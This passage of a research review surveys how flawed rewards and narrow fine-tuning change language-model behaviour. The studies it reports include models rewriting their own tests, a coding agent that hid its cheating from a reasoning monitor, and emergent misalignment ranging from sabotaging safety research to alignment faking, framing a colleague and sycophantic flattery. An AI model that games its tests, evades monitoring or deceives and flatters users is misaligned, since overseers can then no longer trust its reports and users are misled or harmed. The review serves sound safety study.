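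When Lv and colleagues reversed the reward on some questions, the harm was smaller than the number of questions affected would suggest, because the errors did not all push the model toward the same behavior. In Zhu and Kang's main experiment, the wrong answers came from the model itself, so each one rewarded a mistake the model was already prone to make. The loss was still limited because no single trick earned the reward on every question.

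### Errors that favor one behavior

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a trick exists. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a checker that was correct except for one planted error.

| Planted error | What happened |
|---|---|
| Misjudges a random share of answers | Learns more slowly, usually to a similar level |
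| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | Drops the format, then catches up |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stalls below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3 percent |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to 0.6 percent |

With a perfect checker, accuracy reached 85.6 percent. The two trigger words had such different effects because the model changed its answers in different ways to include them. To earn the "Certainly" reward, it put the word at the start of a normal solution. This was harmless in itself, but once nearly every answer earned the reward, the reward no longer pushed the model to improve. With "python", the model wrote imitation code and made up the output, and training then taught it to stop doing the arithmetic.

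A checker can look very accurate before training and still cause a collapse like this. If a model rarely writes "python", the checker's initial error rate is tiny, far below the 40 percent that Qwen tolerated in Lv and colleagues' experiment. Training then raises the error rate by making the misjudged answers more common. In another comparison by Egashira and colleagues, accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while accepting them on both sides caused only a stall, even though the second checker made more errors.

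There is a threshold because training favors the trick only if it gets more reward on average than doing the task properly. Suppose a model gets 70 percent of sums right by doing the arithmetic, and its imitation code is always wrong. If the checker accepts all the code, the code gets 1 point on average and arithmetic gets 0.7, so training favors the code. If the checker accepts only half of it, the code gets 0.5 and training removes it. Egashira and colleagues also found that models didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

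The model also has to find the trick by chance. Egashira and colleagues trained on 256 answers per step. At that rate, an error that affects one answer in a million would appear about once every 3,900 steps, so a short experiment would probably miss it. But once the model has found a trick, training can reinforce it quickly.

Checkers with unplanned flaws can fail the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model used as a judge that tended to approve answers beginning with stock phrases. A model trained against this judge answered with just the words "Thought Process:" 94 percent of the time. With another judge, five of ten runs on a mathematics dataset collapsed, mostly into empty answers. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, the models in training learned to exploit six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, but never the other two.

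Occasional access to a perfect checker helps only to a limited extent. In Egashira and colleagues' setup, using one every ten steps turned a stall into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models kept writing the trigger word.

Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math models only for using the word "python", and their mathematics scores went up. The outcome depended on whether the model was good at writing code. A measure of distance that compares only two reward functions can't account for this, because the same error can help one model and harm another.

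### When honest work rarely pays

In the example with 70 percent accuracy, a trick that works half the time isn't worthwhile, but it would be if the sums were so hard that the model got only 10 percent right. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied this kind of shift by training two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also rewrite the tests, although nothing in their instructions suggested it.

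Training went through three stages, in all five runs with each model:

1. For about the first ten steps, many answers rewrote the tests. Most of these attempts failed, because the new tests still contained checks that the model's own program couldn't pass.
2. Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, but they rarely succeeded.
3. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with commands that simply printed a message. This always passed, and it soon dominated.

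The third stage is unsurprising given the payoffs. A successful rewrite earns 3.5 points, while honest programs average 0.65 points if they all compile but only 5 percent pass the tests.

Wu and Tang confirmed that the models went back to rewriting tests because they rarely earned reward honestly. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting tests, but Llama, which solved fewer, still did. They also limited how many correct solutions could count in each training step, with limits ranging from 50 down to 10. Both models went back to rewriting tests sooner when the limit was lower. Gupta and Joshi report that by the end of the main experiment, Phi-4-mini rewrote the tests 99.9 percent of the time when it could, and solved only 1.2 percent of problems when it couldn't.

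The reward had the same flaw on easy and hard problems, but the flaw did Phi-4-mini little harm on the easy ones. A specification that works well in tests may therefore fail when developers give the system harder work. Wu and Tang point out that this flaw is easy to fix, since developers can deny a model access to its tests. It is harder to prevent a system from influencing the opinions of the people who judge it.

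### Stronger agents and sudden drops

Researchers had found such thresholds before anyone trained language models this way. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar management and an Atari game. They varied the agents' ability by changing their network size, their training time, the precision of their actions and the quality of their observations. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped suddenly as ability increased, because the agent had switched to a different strategy.

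One proxy in the traffic simulation rewarded high average speed, while the true aim was short journeys. Less capable agents helped cars merge onto a highway, but more capable ones held cars on the ramp so that highway traffic could move freely. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If merging slows all 20 to 24 meters per second, the average speed is 24. If the two stay stopped on the ramp and the others drive at 30, the average is 27, even though the two never complete their journeys.

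These sudden drops contrast with the smooth declines that Gao and colleagues measured in language models. A gradual shift in style, repeated across many questions, produces a smooth curve, while a new strategy that works everywhere, like blocking the ramp or rewriting tests, can produce a sudden drop. Such drops are harder to forecast because results from weaker agents may give no sign of them. But Pan and colleagues didn't find a sudden drop with every proxy, so their results don't imply that every flaw leads to one at some level of ability.

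### One altered reward among several

Xu, who proved that behavior can change abruptly when options are tied, also trained versions of a much larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on prompts about safety, human values and general tasks, with a separate reward model for each type of prompt. Two versions differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, but they performed very differently on a range of safety and values tests. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also made a large difference.

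This experiment is closer to how companies train assistants than the arithmetic experiment with a trigger word, but it is weaker evidence. Xu says only that the change to the reward model was slight, and compares one trained model with another. Two runs with identical rewards might also have differed, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the change. A large difference in test scores also doesn't show that the model jumped from one strategy to another.

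Xu also reviews experiments by Fu and colleagues (2025), who rewarded models for correct answers but not for following instructions, such as those about length or language. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on mathematics rose from 13.6 to 28.4 percent, while the share of answers that followed every instruction fell from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that an attribute omitted from the reward eventually falls to its lowest level. In this experiment, instruction-following had fallen by about a third when training stopped.

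Changing a reward to stop cheating can also teach an agent to hide it. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) that Xu discusses, a coding agent learned to cheat in nearly 80 percent of attempts by altering its tests. The team then penalized it whenever a monitor spotted plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The agent solved more problems honestly than before, but it still cheated, and the monitor almost never caught it, because the penalty discouraged visible plans while cheating could still earn reward.

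### A reversed reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an extreme alteration that happened by accident. OpenAI researchers were training GPT-2 to continue passages of text in ways that people liked, and a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. They had told the human judges to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

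A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish. The full training objective was the reward minus the usual KL penalty. Reversing the whole objective turns the penalty into a bonus for writing unlikely text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty itself, and the two reversals canceled out:

| Version | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | reward − penalty | Fluent text that people like |
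| Everything reversed | −reward + penalty | Gibberish |
| The actual bug | −reward − penalty | Fluent text that people rate worst |

Suppose the original model writes explicit text 1 percent of the time and a certain string of gibberish once in a trillion tries. People rate both −3 and everything else 0. With the reward reversed and a KL penalty weight of 0.5, the best policy multiplies the probability of both by e^6, or about 400, before rescaling. Explicit text rises to 80 percent, while the gibberish stays below one in 10 billion. The KL penalty kept the text fluent, as intended, which made the failure worse.

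In later work, Gupta and Joshi report that reversing a list of grading criteria cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some criteria out lowered it less. A reversed checker has a Youden's index (J) of −1, and anyone who reads a few outputs will notice the error. The planted "python" error, however, is nearly invisible at the start of training.

### Accurate rewards that teach badly

As Raychev and colleagues found with story writers, a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better model. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to give helpful answers with three reward models, which agreed with human judgments 85, 75 and 65 percent of the time. In wins minus losses, the assistant trained with the most accurate reward model led the second by only 4 percentage points, but led the third by about 25. The least accurate reward model's scores also varied less, with a variance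 of 0.07 compared with 0.19 for the most accurate, so lower accuracy may not be the only reason the third assistant did worse.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be very slow when a reward model gives answers similar scores, even if it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a good, a fair or a poor answer, and training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(t × score), where t is the amount of training.

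| Reward model | Good | Fair | Poor | Pairs ranked correctly | Good answers at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, bunched | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 37% |
| Less accurate, spread out | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 2 of 3 | 98% |

Training with the accurate reward model would take about 40 times as long to reach 98 percent. Both reward models would eventually lead to the good answer, so the scale of the scores affects only how long that takes. GRPO removes this difference by dividing each group's scores by their spread, though this also magnifies any noise in them. The spread also depends on the language model, which learns little if its answers all score alike. Razin and colleagues therefore concluded that a reward model that works well for training one language model may work poorly for another. They found similar effects in experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

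Their result is about slow learning, which is frustrating but not dangerous. But together with Egashira and colleagues' experiments, it suggests that accuracy is a poor measure of how wrong a specification is. Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks answers correctly, but not how strongly the model prefers one answer to another or whether its mistakes all favor the same trick.

### Tasks without an answer key

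Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The experiments support this, but they cover a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. As in the experiments with gold models, failure on these tasks could not be catastrophic, since a model that gets every sum wrong does no harm.

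People who judge each other's work share biases, such as a dislike of hedging, so their errors are unlikely to cancel out. We therefore can't use the 40 percent error that Qwen tolerated to estimate how much human error is safe.

With human values, the rule the checker applies may itself be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model to answer medical questions and graded its answers against written criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't really meet rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. A strong judge avoided that problem but couldn't make up for criteria that missed what made an answer good. When other judges compared the answers without using the criteria, they preferred the original model's on 78 percent of the questions.

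## Small training changes that shift a language model's conduct broadly

The experiments with faulty checkers mostly measured damage on the task the model was practicing, but training on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small new dataset. It contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterward, the model gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

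### What the insecure code changed

Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley's team found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and in 6 percent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change, and what the code implies about whoever wrote it seems to matter.

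Training on data other than bad code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on the incorrect answers but not the correct ones. When the team asked a model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice had a similar effect, even though the model received only scores, not example answers.

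Betley's dataset of six thousand examples was very small compared with a model's original training data. But every answer in it put the user at risk, so it was a badly wrong specification of how to treat people. When Wang's team mixed good and bad examples, misalignment appeared once about 25 percent of the health answers or 75 percent of the code was bad. At either level, the average error on the training set is large.

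### Large differences between models

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. They measured the change in each behavior as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

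If a model deceived people in 60 percent of tests before training and 80 percent afterward, the shift is 0.5. The table gives averages over the datasets for five of the models.

| Model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Sycophancy | Help with weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
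| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Size doesn't explain the differences. Some of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, since its scores on ordinary tests fell by almost 7 points. The training method left parts of Qwen3.8's unusual network unchanged, which may explain why it was immune. The team trained each model only once on each dataset, so the table doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

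Training on the insecure code that started this research had little effect on these eight models. On average, it produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, though it made discriminatory answers more common, with a shift of 0.18. Other data can have a much larger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

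### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters from its original training text, and that training on bad examples strengthens the unpleasant ones. Wang's team looked for these characters with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity removed most of their bad behavior.

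Later work found similar structures in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time by strengthening single features. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three separately trained versions of a small Qwen model. Three of the five highest-ranked attention heads (components that carry information between words) were in the same places in all three versions.

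Before any harmful training, Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read identical answers twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The difference in the model's internal activity lay along similar directions in four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions during training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. Adding the original directions to the model without training it on bad data raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior in the training data, so the method couldn't prevent broad misalignment while preserving the narrow behavior.

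One possible reason the model doesn't learn only to write bad code is that the training examples may act as evidence about their author. Suppose that before training, a model treats one author in 1,000 as generally malicious, one in 100,000 as malicious only about code, and the rest as careful. A careful author writes flawed code without warning 1 percent of the time, and either kind of malicious author does so 90 percent of the time. After three flawed examples, a generally malicious author is about 730 times as likely as a careful one. A generally malicious author also stays 100 times as likely as one who is malicious only about code, however many examples follow, because both predict the code equally well. If users ask for flawed code for a class, careful authors supply it too, so the examples aren't evidence of malice.

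Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but experiments suggest that the broad change is easier to learn. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a post from January 2026, earlier researchers found that a generally misaligned model fits the narrow training data better than a narrowly misaligned one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of varying the learning rate while training on risky financial advice, hoping for a narrower result. None produced a model that fitted the data as well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

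Nadaf's results fit the idea less well. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model toward misaligned answers about 7 percent harder than a first step on the same code with educational requests. A first step on harmless chat pushed it harder than either. After 375 steps, the versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time and the educational versions 4.5 to 8.0 percent, the reverse of what Betley's team found in GPT-4o. Domingues and colleagues say the explanation is still contested.

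### Gradual onset and incomplete repair

Zhang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment usually rose steadily during training as the model fitted the bad data more closely. Internal changes can appear before visible ones. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. A developer relying on that test would have detected no misalignment until the share of bad data was several times higher.

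This misalignment is also easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang's team further trained the GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, and about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5 percent, even though the misalignment had come from training on code. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors had not returned to their original level after 180 training steps.

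Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions less than 0.4 percent of the time when asked in the usual way. When told to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the bad training data, it did so 22.3 percent of the time. When they instead trained the model on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code, the rate with the Python instruction was 0.41 percent, still about ten times the rate without it.

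The cue can be an ordinary topic. The same team trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. It would have passed tests that never mention the sea, for much the same reason that random checks miss a narrow spike in a proxy reward.

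### A comparison with pleiotropy

Part of this pattern resembles pleiotropy in biology, where one mutation affects several traits. Here one dataset alters several behaviors, apparently because those behaviors share internal directions in the model. This is some evidence that a single error could damage many components of value at once.

However, these traits are only loosely linked, so a model with one may not have the others. In the table of open models, Gemma-4-31B became much more deceptive but barely more sycophantic. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of trained models that had given the same share of misaligned answers to Betley's questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behavior differed by more than 0.2.

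A more important difference is that a mutation has the same effect whatever caused it, while training GPT-4o on the same insecure code had different effects depending on why the user had asked for the code. A pleiotropic mutation may also improve one trait while harming another, since the traits depend on shared chemistry. Emergent misalignment mostly pushes behavior toward what people would call villainous, probably because human writing groups those behaviors together. We therefore can't use measurements of pleiotropy in genes to predict how far an error in a model's values will spread.

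### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Betley's dataset was artificial, but developers often give models imperfect rewards by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat in coding environments the company used for real training. The team first told the models about possible cheats, either in the prompt or through specially written documents. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' aims (described in Jose and Stastny, *Shallow Beliefs*, 2026, and Golechha, Black and Bloom, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026).

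A short instruction in the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this spread, though the models still learned to cheat. Researchers call this method *inoculation prompting*. The result fits the explanation based on evidence about an author, because cheating suggests bad character only when it breaks a rule.

Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would usually fail. The prompt described ways to cheat, such as exiting the program before any test ran. They averaged ten measures of misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test, an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. In the five runs where the model learned to cheat without inoculation, it scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation lines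 such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", models that learned to cheat scored about the same as models that never did.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, got less consistent results with four other open models. All four learned to cheat in most settings when the prompt described the cheats. In the most misaligned of these runs, the average rate of bad behavior was only 4.0 to 6.4 percent, but it varied widely between tests. One version of Olmo-32B framed its colleague 27 percent of the time, and a version of Olmo-7B that had learned about the cheats from documents did so 65 percent of the time. In another setup, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, became less misaligned. Jose and Stastny add that the institute's team found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

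Wang and colleagues had earlier trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight. Cheating can therefore lead to worse conduct, but how much worse depends on the model, the training and the test.

### How much a sentence can change

The inoculating instruction changes the text only slightly but changes its meaning substantially. Without the instruction, the model learns from every successful cheat to do what its developers don't want, whereas the instruction permits the same cheat. The number of changed words is therefore a poor measure of the size of the change, as the number of changed bits was for the reward with its sign flipped.

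The effect of a particular wording is also hard to predict. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on insecure code greatly reduced the misalignment that models showed once the line was removed. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with this line still gave misaligned answers when given a prompt such as "You are a direct, honest assistant".

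In another experiment, the same team trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31 percent of tests that used the 90 answers' format. The team then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler when tested without an instruction. They did so nearly every time when given the training instruction, and the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also often triggered it. According to a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, longer training sometimes weakens inoculation.

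Developers would like to put such guidance into the model itself, as Anthropic does when it trains Claude on a written constitution. Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could replace the instruction. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented articles and other texts saying that cheating on tests helps developers find flaws and is compatible with good conduct. The model seemed convinced, as it defended this view in debates and judged its own cheating more favorably. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

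Documents worked better when they created a new link. A model trained on documents saying that models that cheat prefer to judge actions by their consequences gave more answers that judged actions this way after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also describe how Li and colleagues (2026) used documents to link a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values. Training on one then strengthened the other. Written principles can evidently shape how later training generalizes. But Jose and Stastny suspect that their own documents were too weak to undo the link between cheating and bad character, which the model had learned from vastly more text. They used one model and far less training than a company might, so a real constitution could work better. Still, a model's ability to explain and defend a principle is weak evidence that the principle will govern its later conduct.

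### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A small training change also altered ChatGPT's behavior. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

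OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. If that is right, the changes interacted much like mutations with sign epistasis, where a mutation that helps alone does harm in combination with others.

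When two answers score almost the same, a small change in the weights on different rewards can change which one training favors. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 1.0. If ratings count for 25 percent of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.875 to 0.85. If they count for 30 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.86 to 0.85. Continued training would then favor flattery in similar choices. This differs from emergent misalignment because the change can be explained without a hidden malicious persona in the model.

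OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial had the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied partly on whether users liked the answers.

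By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company then promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behavior problems as possible reasons to block a release.

In this case a flawed specification did real but limited harm, and people corrected it within days. Grace had this kind of correction in mind when she argued that people could keep adjusting imperfect systems. The correction depended on the fault being visible in ordinary conversations and on OpenAI still having a good version to restore. The public cases are a biased sample, because a fault that nobody notices doesn't lead to a rollback. A model that misbehaved only on rare cues could stay in use much longer.

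### Links that spread good conduct

If bad behaviors are linked, good ones may be too. Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, one of Betley's coauthors, raises the possibility of "emergent alignment", in which narrow training in good behavior makes a model better in general. Health advice was used to repair GPT-4o, which is evidence for this. A developer who can't list everything people value might then need only enough good examples to strengthen a generally decent character, which would lead the model to behave well in cases the examples don't cover.

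But that repair began with a model that OpenAI had already trained extensively to behave well, and the insecure code had probably left most of that training intact. Restoring good conduct in such a model may be much easier than creating it from scratch. Good narrow data also doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions, even the highest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated ones caused the most.

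Links between traits also change the odds of an extreme result, as with Moorhouse's factors that rise and fall together. Suppose a model needs ten good traits, and training gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If the traits are independent, training gets all ten right 60 percent of the time and all ten wrong about once in 10 trillion tries. If the traits always succeed or fail together, it gets all ten right 95 percent of the time and all ten wrong 5 percent of the time. Real models fall between these two cases because their traits are only partly linked.
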